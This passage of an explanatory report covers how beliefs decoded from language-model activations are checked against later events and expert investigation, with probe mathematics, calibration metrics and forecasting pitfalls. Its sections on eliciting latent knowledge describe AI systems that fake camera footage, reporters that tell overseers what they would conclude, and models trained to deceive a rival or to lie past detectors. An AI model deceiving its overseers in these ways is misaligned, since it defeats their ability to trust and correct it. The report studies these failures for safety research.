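# Checking decoded AI beliefs against later events and expert investigation

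## What is a decoded belief, and what does it mean to check one?

A decoded belief is a claim about the world, usually with a probability, that researchers read from a language model's internal computations rather than from the text it writes. The procedure they use to read it is called a decoder. To check a decoded belief, researchers wait for an event that settles whether the claim is true, or pay experts to investigate it, and then compare the answer with the decoder's output.

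Researchers decode a model's beliefs because its text is weak evidence of what it has worked out. Language models first learn by predicting human writing, and people often write false things. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short account of the problem by the research group EleutherAI, points out that the most likely continuation of a text may therefore be false.

This report uses the word "belief" for convenience. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also use it as operational shorthand and acknowledge that their decoders may track something related, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four stricter criteria for calling a representation belief-like, all of them matters of degree. The representation should be accurate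 on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in choosing what to output.

### Activations and probes

A language model turns each input token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers, which alter the numbers and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token.

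The simplest decoder is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations while they leave the model itself unchanged. Write h for the activations at one layer on the last token of a statement, the only token that has received information from all the others. The probe holds one weight for every number in h (the list of weights is w) and a constant b, and it computes

probability that the statement is true = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

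The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts the total, including the constant, to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose h had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, and training had produced weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −0.4. The total is 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement's activations lie.

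The weights w are fitted to labelled examples by adjusting them step by step to reduce the log loss, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. In the toy case above, the loss would be 0.20 if the statement were true and 1.70 if it were false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, through the model and recorded h for each. They subtracted the average activation, left out b, fitted w on 1,116 of the statements and kept 478 for testing. From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true from false city statements almost perfectly.

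Only the labels make a probe a truth probe, because nothing in the formula is specific to truth. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies the same expression and the same loss to a question about grammar. Other decoders are more elaborate. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, pool activations over a whole passage of reasoning, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that answer ordinary questions about activations. These also have to learn from examples, so they depend on the supply of right answers.

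### Where the right answers come from

Researchers can generate as many correct labels as they need for a board game. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) trained a model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and then tried to recover the state of all 64 squares from its activations. The moves determine the position, so a short program can correctly label every square after every move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) had 3.5 million games for training linear probes and tested the probes on 1,000 others. The best probe reached 99.6% accuracy. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended this work to newer language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

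To check a decoded belief about the world at large, someone has to know the answer already. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that a good test set must leave out future world events, much of economics and philosophy, and any unsettled science. They add that people would very much like to know what a model thinks about these questions.

An invented example shows how the difficulty varies. Imagine a model that reviews chemical plants. It reads maintenance logs, sensor records and engineering drawings, and a decoder reads its activations for claims about each plant. Here are three of them:

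- "This plant will report a leak within a year."
- "This valve is already corroded."
- "A rare chain of failures would empty the tank."

Checking the claim about the leak takes little effort but requires waiting a year, and the result counts only if no information about the outcome reached the model or the decoder beforehand (a problem statisticians call leakage). The claim about the valve is already true or false, but to find out, a crew has to shut down the line, remove the valve and examine it. The claim about the tank can hardly be checked at all. If engineers expect such a chain of failures once in ten thousand years, watching the plant will not settle whether the claim is true, and nobody will cause the failures deliberately to test it. Specialists can examine some of the links, but they have to rely on judgement for the whole chain, and that judgement may be wrong in the same way as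 everyone else's.

A claim's resolution is the point at which an event or an investigation settles it. A case is checkable if the checkers can resolve it with the money and time they are willing to spend, so a larger budget or a longer wait can make more cases checkable. In a spot-check, the checkers resolve a sample of the decoded beliefs and use the results to judge the decoder on all of them, including the one about the tank.

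### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, named the underlying problem and gave its standard example. An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows it still in place. A predictor that correctly forecasts the faked footage must have computed the tampering, so the information is inside the system, and the problem is how to extract it.

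One approach is to train a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can label its answers only in simple scenes, where they can follow everything that happens. Training on those labels could produce either of two very different reporters. A direct translator restates in human terms what the predictor has computed, while a human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. When the labellers judge correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same training loss, but their answers differ in scenes that would fool a person. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the simulator because it copies the mistakes.

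The checkers need not be people. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) draws the same contrast for language models whose outputs suit whatever the evaluator can currently observe. Any system that reports what its checkers would conclude, instead of what it believes, can be called an "evaluation simulator". In the chemical plant, a direct translator would report corrosion whenever the model's activations represent corrosion, while an evaluation simulator would report whatever an engineer would write after reading the same maintenance log. The two reports match for every valve whose log is accurate.

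*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the obstacle using observable and latent variables. In its example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences all of these, but the developers have no measurement of it, so it is latent for them and their training feedback cannot depend on it directly. The paper's impossibility theorem concerns training strategies that rely on behaviour alone. Whether a variable is latent depends on who is asking and when. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An inspection likewise makes the valve observable, but no instrument is in prospect that would do the same for the tank.

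### Truth, representation and report

A check compares the decoder's output with the facts. The output is meant to describe what the model represents, which nobody observes directly. The output, the model's representation and the facts can all differ from one another.

A model can represent something false as true, because its training data were wrong or because it drew a bad inference. The usual labels do not allow for this. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note that "true" in their data means true of the world, whatever the model's hidden beliefs may be. Their experiment is also a good attempt to distinguish a weak representation from a weak decoder. They altered simple true and false statements with typos, translations and odd word order, then trained new probes on the altered versions. These probes still separated true from false less well than on the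 original wording. Because the probes had been trained on the altered wording, Haller and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's representations.

The decoder can also misreport a sound representation. Othello-GPT is the clearest example. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, accuracy was about 75%. When they instead classified squares by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99.6%. The model had been tracking the position in a form that the first probes did not fit. The researchers also changed which moves the model treated as legal by pushing its activations along the probe's directions, which is good evidence that the model uses this representation.

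A third possibility is that the decoder reports something that merely accompanies truth in the training examples. The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on layers 4 to 10 did almost perfectly on plain city statements but got nearly all the negated ones backwards, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They had picked up a mixture of truth and grammatical form. In an earlier post, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein list other properties that a probe could track without anyone noticing, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". Extra training examples can rule out the confusion with negation, but "easy to verify" is harder to rule out because nobody can label a statement that nobody can verify.

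The model's text can differ from all of this. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains Bob. In one task, a Bob prompt leads the model to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 37 + 15 = 62. Probes trained only on Alice prompts usually still indicated the correct answer on Bob prompts. On AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. This is encouraging, though it was not guaranteed. On Alice prompts, the correct answer and the model's upcoming output are the same, so the probe could have learned to track either one.

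Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar gap in role-play. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and it adopted the character in 98% of identity tests. Yet when they examined claims that people of the period believed but are now known to be false, such as that an aether carries light, the claims moved only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones.

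### Measuring how well a decoder does

A decoded probability of 70% need not be the model's own degree of confidence, as *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* warns, because training penalises only the decoder for the number it gives. We can still check how good the decoder's probabilities are against later events. Suppose it gives four plants leak probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and a year later the plants at 0.9 and 0.4 have reported leaks while the other two have not.

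Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts after one converts each probability into a yes or a no, normally at 0.5.

- The verdicts are yes, yes, no, no; the outcomes are yes, no, yes, no.
- Two of the four match, so accuracy is 50%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a decoder that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

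- The squared distances are 0.01, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.01.
- Their average, the Brier score, is 0.185.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that exaggerating confidence does not improve the expected score. If 70% of a group of claims are true, answering 0.7 to all of them gives an average score of 0.21, while answering 1.0 gives a worse score of 0.30.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the probabilities given to claims are from how often the claims come true. For example, claims given a probability of 70% should come true about 70% of the time. To calculate ECE, we sort the claims into bins by probability, find the gap in each bin between the average probability and the fraction of claims that came true, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims. Four plants are too few for this, so the next example uses a hundred.

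- Of 60 plants at 0.8, 42 leak (70%, a gap of 0.10); of 40 plants at 0.3, 12 leak (30%, no gap).
- ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Sarfati and colleagues apply the same formula to a model's confidence that its forecast is correct.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. It depends only on the order of the probabilities. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every true claim ranks above every false one.

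- Pairing each leaking plant with each sound one gives 0.9 against 0.6, 0.9 against 0.1, 0.4 against 0.6 and 0.4 against 0.1.
- The leaking plant comes out higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

A decoder can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If 10% of plants leak in a year, a decoder that gives every plant 0.10 has 90% accuracy, a Brier score of 0.09 and an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is no help in deciding which plant to inspect. A decoder that gives 0.99 to every plant that will leak and 0.98 to every plant that will not has a perfect AUROC and, with both values in one bin, an ECE of about 0.88. An inspector with time for only a few plants would much prefer the second decoder, but an insurer who used its probabilities to set premiums would overcharge nearly everyone.

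## What does a correct or incorrect result say about the decoder?

The formulas for accuracy, the Brier score, ECE and AUROC include no term for what the model represents, so a check compares the decoder's output with what is true in the world and gives only indirect evidence about the model's belief.

Suppose a decoder produces the claim that a particular valve is corroded, and a crew removes the valve and finds that it is. A correct or incorrect result could have several explanations.

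| The model represents the valve as | The decoder reports | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| corroded | corroded | hit | The decoder matched a correct model |
| corroded | sound | miss | The decoder misread a correct model |
| sound | sound | miss | The decoder matched a mistaken model |
| sound | corroded | hit | The decoder misread a mistaken model and was right anyway |
| neither | either | hit or miss | There was no belief to read |

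A decoder can often be right without reading the model's beliefs. If nine in ten old valves are corroded, a decoder that always outputs "corroded" is right 90% of the time. A decoder may also have learned about valves from its own training labels. Suppose one supplier's valves corrode quickly, and the model's activations encode the supplier because its name is in the maintenance log. A probe trained on inspected valves can learn the connection even if the model never did, and the knowledge is then in the probe's weights. Or the decoder may be an evaluation simulator, which reports what people would conclude from the evidence. If engineers who read the log usually judge corrosion correctly, the simulator will usually be right too.

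A large number of checks does not remove the ambiguity. Let m be the share of claims on which the model is right, and f the share of its beliefs that the decoder reports correctly. If the decoder's errors are unrelated to the model's, then for yes/no claims

accuracy = m·f + (1 − m)(1 − f).

The last term covers the claims on which the decoder's error cancels the model's. A perfect decoder (f = 1) scores 80% on a model that is right 80% of the time. A decoder that misreads one belief in six also scores 80% on a model that is right 95% of the time.

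A wrong result is easier to interpret if we know in advance how likely the model is to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the problem to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start with whether it is raining, because the speaker is almost certainly right about that, and leave monetary policy for later. If a decoder gets "Paris is in France" wrong for a capable model, the decoder is probably at fault, but a wrong answer about the valve could come from either the decoder or the model. They also suggest including claims whose truth no model could determine, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A decoder that gives confident answers to those is not reporting a reasonable belief.

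### Two decoders that mostly agree

Suppose decoder A is meant to read the model's beliefs, while decoder B reports informed opinion, as a panel of engineers would. They give the same answer to 940 of 1,000 yes/no questions. Checking those answers can't show which decoder is more accurate, because the two are either both right or both wrong. On each of the other 60 questions, exactly one of them is right.

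A random check of 50 questions will contain about three disagreements (50 × 0.06). Suppose A is right on 70% of all disagreements, or 42 of the 60, and both decoders are right on 900 of the questions where they agree. Over all 1,000 questions, A's accuracy is then 94.2% and B's is 91.8%. In a sample of 50, that is a difference of about one question, which is too small to show that A is better.

To work out how many checks would be enough, compare two hypotheses: either A is right on 70% of disagreements, or B is. Each disagreement that A wins is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely under the hypothesis that favours A, so it multiplies the odds for A by 7/3. Each one that B wins divides them by 7/3. If A really is the better decoder, then over n disagreements it wins 0.7n and loses 0.3n on average, which makes the expected evidence

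(7/3)^(0.4n) to 1.

- Three disagreements give about 2.8 to 1.
- Nine give about 21 to 1, and finding nine takes about 9/0.06 = 150 random checks.

These figures come from averaging the logarithm of the odds, so a single run can differ. If A wins six of nine, the evidence favors A by 13 to 1, and if it wins seven, by 69 to 1. About one time in ten, B wins most of the nine and the evidence wrongly favors B. Checkers who looked only at disagreements would need far fewer checks.

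If the 150 checks favour A, it is probably more accurate than informed opinion, but it may still not be reading the model's beliefs. It might have learned the supplier's record from its labels, or it might report the opinion of better engineers than B's. A decoder that reported the model's beliefs exactly could also look worse than B. If the model were wrong on 42 of the 60 disputed questions, that decoder would be wrong on the same 42.

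Two decoders can agree on every case of one kind and disagree on every case of another. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and reverse it for a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials gets the same labels whether its designer wants it to learn the truth or the prescribed answer. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer ranks the trials backwards by the true bit.

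Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived the rival on every test trial. Probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, while probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000. In another model, Llama-3.1-8B, two probes had perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. More ally trials, however many, would not have shown which probe to trust. The probes trained on both kinds had about twice as many examples. They may also just be detecting a stored copy of the bit, because the prompt states it. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the bit can be decoded, not that the model believes or uses it.

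### What to compare a decoder with

A decoder's score is more informative when compared with the scores of methods that have no access to the model's beliefs or that need no decoder. The easiest comparison is with the model's stated answer. If asking the model works as well, the decoder adds nothing. This also applies to probes of forecasting models. Recording the probability the model gives to "yes" as well as the word it outputs is worthwhile, because the probability can contain information that the word does not.

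A text-only classifier learns from the same labels as a probe but sees only the words. It could also learn the supplier's record, so a probe that does no better than the classifier gives no evidence that the model's own processing contributed anything. Human consensus is decoder B from the example, and the informative questions are those on which the consensus is wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can represent opinion and truth separately. They trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that people of a historical period believed from other falsehoods, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to that of their truth probe. This separation is harder to test for current beliefs, because today's consensus also supplies most of the labels.

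Researchers can also shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which should then perform at chance on new questions. If it does better, something in the procedure is inflating the scores, such as choosing the best of many layers after looking at the test results. Shuffling does not rule out the supplier problem, because it destroys that connection along with every other. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the labels but replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, then trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model, so in this case the probes depended on something the model had learned.

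### When a probe beats the model's own answer

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli apply most of these comparisons to one task. They gave language models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They wrote out 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas each, which made 600 problems. Each problem appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change of meaning, usually a reversal from positive to negative. This gave 1,200 trials with labels that are correct by construction.

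The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The researchers trained linear probes on 29 of the 30 structures and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. They also measured the model's margin, its internal score for YES minus its score for NO just before it answers.

| Measurement on Qwen3-0.6B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.500 |
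| Classifier on a separate, frozen text encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
| Probe, with the premises removed | 0.817 |
| Probe, with premises from another problem | 0.828 |
| The model's YES–NO margin | 0.887 |
| Probe, with the right premises | 0.964 |

The probe beat every alternative, and a test that shuffled the labels within each structure showed that its result was very unlikely to be chance (p ≤ 0.001). But a probe that never saw the premises still reached 0.817, which means much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. The best evidence that the model had worked out the logic comes from false conclusions that swap the roles of two things but keep the same words. On these conclusions, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

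The margin matters more for anyone deciding whether to build a decoder. It was above zero on every trial, which is why the model always said YES, but it was usually higher when the conclusion followed. Moving the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on the other structures raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, without access to its activations. The probe's AUROC advantage over the margin was 0.076 for this model, but only 0.010 and 0.008 for the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The probe still gave the right answer on 63% of the 82 trials that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

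Villuri and colleagues also ran a maze task, in which each candidate answer stated an ant's final position after a series of moves. The wrong answers were the true endpoints of other paths, so it was impossible to tell from an answer alone whether it was correct. On paths of four to six steps, the probe scored 0.581 and the margin 0.538, and the researchers concluded that there was no hidden answer to find. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe on the 4-billion-parameter model (0.947 against 0.818).

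The models are small, the problems are artificial, and the probes show only a correlation with the right answer. Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust any report of hidden knowledge that compares a probe only with the model's final answer.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), the full paper behind the post on lie detectors, makes the best-known case against treating probes as belief detectors. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt probes designed by the computer scientists Azaria and Mitchell, using LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. They trained the probes on statements about several subjects and tested them on a different one. On scientific facts, a probe on the last layer was 82.6% accurate. When they negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%,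 worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%.

They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that uses no truth labels. It takes a statement and its negation, to which the probe gives probabilities p and q, and trains the probe to reduce

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term of the loss pushes the two probabilities to add to 1, and the second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to every sentence. On their data, the probes reached a very low loss while their accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. Some probes had learned to detect which sentence contained a negation. A probe that assigns 1 to every plain sentence and 0 to every negated one has a loss of zero but is right only half the time.

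Their deeper objection would apply even to better probes. On the statements that researchers can label, truth coincides with properties like being commonly believed. Coherence tests don't separate these properties either, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1. A decoder that detects informed opinion rather than truth could therefore pass both the labeled tests and the coherence tests.

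The replies mostly concern negation. Bao and colleagues argue that weaker models, rather than the probes, were at fault. They trained probes on positive statements in six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed in all six subjects with Llama-2-7B, succeeded in four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded in all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The standard for success was low (any AUROC above 0.5), but the trend supports their explanation. If they are right, some of the earlier misses were accurate readings of a model that handled negation poorly. Poulis and colleagues describe further work that uses a two-dimensional subspace to recover the truth of both negated and non-negated sentences.

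A decoder that succeeds on both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" may still be detecting common opinion rather than truth, because both statements are widely believed and easy to look up.

Herrmann and Levinstein later tried to do better by combining four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), each too weak a test alone. Checking claims against the world mainly gives evidence about accuracy. We can test coherence without knowing any answers, since we know that the number of stars is odd or even without counting them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models show little exact coherence of the formal kind it tests, and recommends measuring how far they depart from it.

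Whether a decoder works equally well across subjects matters most for spot-checks, because uniform performance would justify using it on subjects that haven't been checked. The evidence is mixed. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on different tasks relied on almost entirely different activations and generally failed to transfer, though Poulis and colleagues cite work in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer.

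To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes appropriately. In the plant, they could push the activations for "this valve is corroded" towards false and see whether the model stops recommending a replacement. If it did, that would be good evidence that the model relies on the representation. But nobody knows in general what a model should do with a true belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help an honest system to inform people and a dishonest one to deceive them.

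### Labelling what a model believes

The most informative checks would be cases where the model has a false belief and the decoder reports that belief. To recognise such a case, researchers need to know what the model believes without relying on the decoder. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why this is hard in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Their paper is about strategic deception, but it is relevant here because labelling a statement as deceptive requires knowing whether the model believes it.

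A false statement does not show that a model believes something else, because the model may be mistaken. Researchers also cannot assume that what a model believes in one conversation is what it believes in another. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen, a different AI model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. In role-play scenarios from MASK, a set of honesty tests, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly again. If a decoder had reported "I am Qwen" in the first experiment, it might have read Gemini's belief correctly even though the statement was false.

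This makes failures in role-play harder to interpret. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists, for *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The researchers attribute this to training data in which truth is mixed up with other properties. Their explanation is plausible, especially since Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play barely changed their truth readings, but those readings also came from a probe.

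Researchers can label a model's beliefs by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes that it knows a statement is false, the label is fairly reliable. But this finds only beliefs the model puts into words, and a detector that does well on them may be responding to the words rather than the belief. Researchers can also implant a belief by training the model on invented documents that treat it as fact. They then have to check that the model adopted it, which again requires finding out what the model believes. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which implanting worked for some beliefs and failed for others, particularly implausible ones.

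*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) combined training with chain-of-thought checks to produce 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. When a prompt told the model to lie, four lie detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the chain of thought still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the selection of models favoured beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

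For some claims there may be no exact belief to label. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. This works well for animals because we know roughly what they want, so we can infer what they believe from what they do. With a language model, we are often unsure both what it wants and what it believes. Even a clear human belief leaves some details open. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no particular belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. A model that represents a valve as corroded may represent nothing definite about how deep the corrosion goes, so whether the decoder's reading counts as correct could depend on the inspector's threshold for "corroded".

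A model's actions can narrow the possibilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use by setting out formal tests of whether a model's decisions fit the beliefs researchers elicit from it. If the plant's model could order parts, the checkers could see whether it orders a replacement for a valve it calls sound. They would still have to rule out other reasons for the order, such as a rule to replace every valve after ten years.

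## How is a decoded prediction tested against a later event?

The most reliable test is to record what the decoder predicts before anyone knows the outcome, then compare it with what happens. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard for evaluating a forecaster, but it can take months or years. Researchers who can't wait that long use events that have already happened. They then have to make sure that no information about those events has reached the model or the decoder, which is hard.

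### The live procedure

Take the claim "This plant will report a leak within a year", and suppose the checkers want to test a decoder on 100 plants. They would do the following:

1. Freeze the model, the decoder and the threshold (the probability above which a prediction counts as a yes).
2. Write the rules that decide how each question resolves.
3. Record all 100 predictions with a date.
4. Wait until all 100 questions have fallen due.
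5. Score all 100, and publish the ambiguous outcomes along with the clear ones.

Freezing has to cover everything that could affect a prediction, including the prompt, the documents the model reads, the layer the probe uses and the threshold, which is easy to overlook. Moving the threshold can change accuracy a great deal, as it did for the small model that Villuri and colleagues tested, so checkers who chose it after seeing which plants had leaked could make a poor decoder look good. A drawback of freezing is that if the developer replaces the model during the year, the result applies to a model that nobody uses any more.

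The resolution rules should state what counts as a leak, which source settles the matter and by what date. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes a "clairvoyance test" for such rules, in which a clairvoyant should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. The paper's question about nuclear weapons required an official declaration and at least one verifiable test explosion for a yes, so a state with a secret arsenal counts as a no. A stricter prompt, for an automated resolver in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), instructs a language model to apply the written criteria literally, even against a reasonable reading of the question, and to list its links and search queries so that others can check the answer.

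Literal rules reduce disputes, but they can change what the test measures. If official reports settle whether a plant leaked, a plant that hides a leak is scored as not leaking. A decoder that correctly reports that the model represents the plant as leaking then loses points, while an evaluation simulator that predicts what the reports will say gains points. Long-range forecasts also need a fallback source in the rules, because, as the funder Open Philanthropy points out, the data needed to judge a forecast may no longer be reliable when the forecast falls due.

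The checkers can give the predictions to an outside party or publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that would change if anyone edited the predictions. On the same day, they should record the rival methods' predictions, such as the model's stated answer, a text-only classifier's output and the base rate. The plants' operators should not see any of these predictions during the year, because a warning might lead them to make a repair that prevents the leak.

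Some outcomes will be unclear even under careful rules. Suppose that, out of 100 plants, four report a smell of solvent but never confirm a release, and the decoder is right about 80 of the other 96. Its accuracy is 83% if the checkers drop the four unclear cases, 84% if they count them as hits and 80% if they count them as misses. Publishing all three figures shows readers how much the unclear cases affect the result. If the checkers could drop cases without reporting it, they could call an outcome ambiguous whenever the decoder got it wrong.

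Resolvers also make mistakes. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions resolved with the help of an AI search tool. Under the log loss, one such mistake can swamp many good predictions. A decoder that gives 0.999 to a leak normally loses 0.001, but it loses 6.9 if someone records the leak as a no. A decoder can therefore improve its expected log loss by hiding its confidence. Paleka and colleagues work out the best amount of hiding for a simple case, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share η of the outcomes is recorded the wrong way round. The decoder does best if it never goes below t or above 1 − t, where

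t = 2η/(1 + 2η).

If 5% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a decoder that kept its probabilities between about 0.09 and 0.91 would score better than one that reported the exact probabilities.

The Brier score can also undervalue skill at predicting rare accidents. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 questions with an even chance of a yes and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. The first predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the even questions, and averages 0.125. The second knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the even questions, where the first scores 0.25, and averages about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the average favours the second forecaster, although a chemical plant operator would prefer the first. The checkers can avoid this problem by scoring rare events separately.

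### Why the whole set has to fall due

Of the 100 plants, suppose 20 will leak, at times spread evenly over the year. A leak settles its question on the day it happens, but a plant that doesn't leak settles its question only when the year ends. At mid-year, 10 questions have resolved, and every one of them is a yes. Here is how two useless decoders would score:

| Decoder | Measure | Mid-year (10 resolved) | Year's end (100 resolved) |
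|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | Accuracy | 100% | 20% |
| Always says "yes" (probability 1) | Brier score | 0 | 0.80 |
| Always gives 0.2 | Brier score | 0.64 | 0.16 |

A decoder that always gives a probability of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated over the full year, but at mid-year it looks badly underconfident because the only questions resolved by then are about plants that have leaked.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) names and demonstrates this problem using questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The dataset ended on 1 August 2024, but 35 of its events already had a known outcome despite being due to resolve later. These made up only 1.7% of the sample, but including them visibly shifted the calibration curve.

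Even after every question has resolved, grouping the questions by when the event occurred can mislead the checkers. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look miscalibrated within such groups. Of the 100 questions about the plants, the 10 that resolved in the first half of the year were all yeses, while only 10 of the other 90 (11%) were. The decoder that always gives 0.2 therefore seems too low for the early leaks and too high for everything else. To compare short and long horizons, the checkers have to group questions by the deadline they set at the start.

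A scoring rule can create a related incentive to exaggerate. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined a rule that weights each forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's life in which they took part. If a question planned for 100 days resolves after 10, someone who forecast during those 10 days gets credit for full participation instead of a tenth. Early in the question's life, forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by exaggerating the chance of any outcome that could end the question early. Their example is a two-year question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis. If war came, it would probably come soon, so forecasters would have had a reason to overstate its probability when an honest estimate was most valuable. Tuning a decoder on such a score would teach it the same exaggeration.

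If the checkers need a result by the end of June, they can ask a second question at the start: "Will this plant report a leak by 30 June?" The question then resolves for all 100 plants on the same day, with 10 yes and 90 no.

### Backtesting on past events

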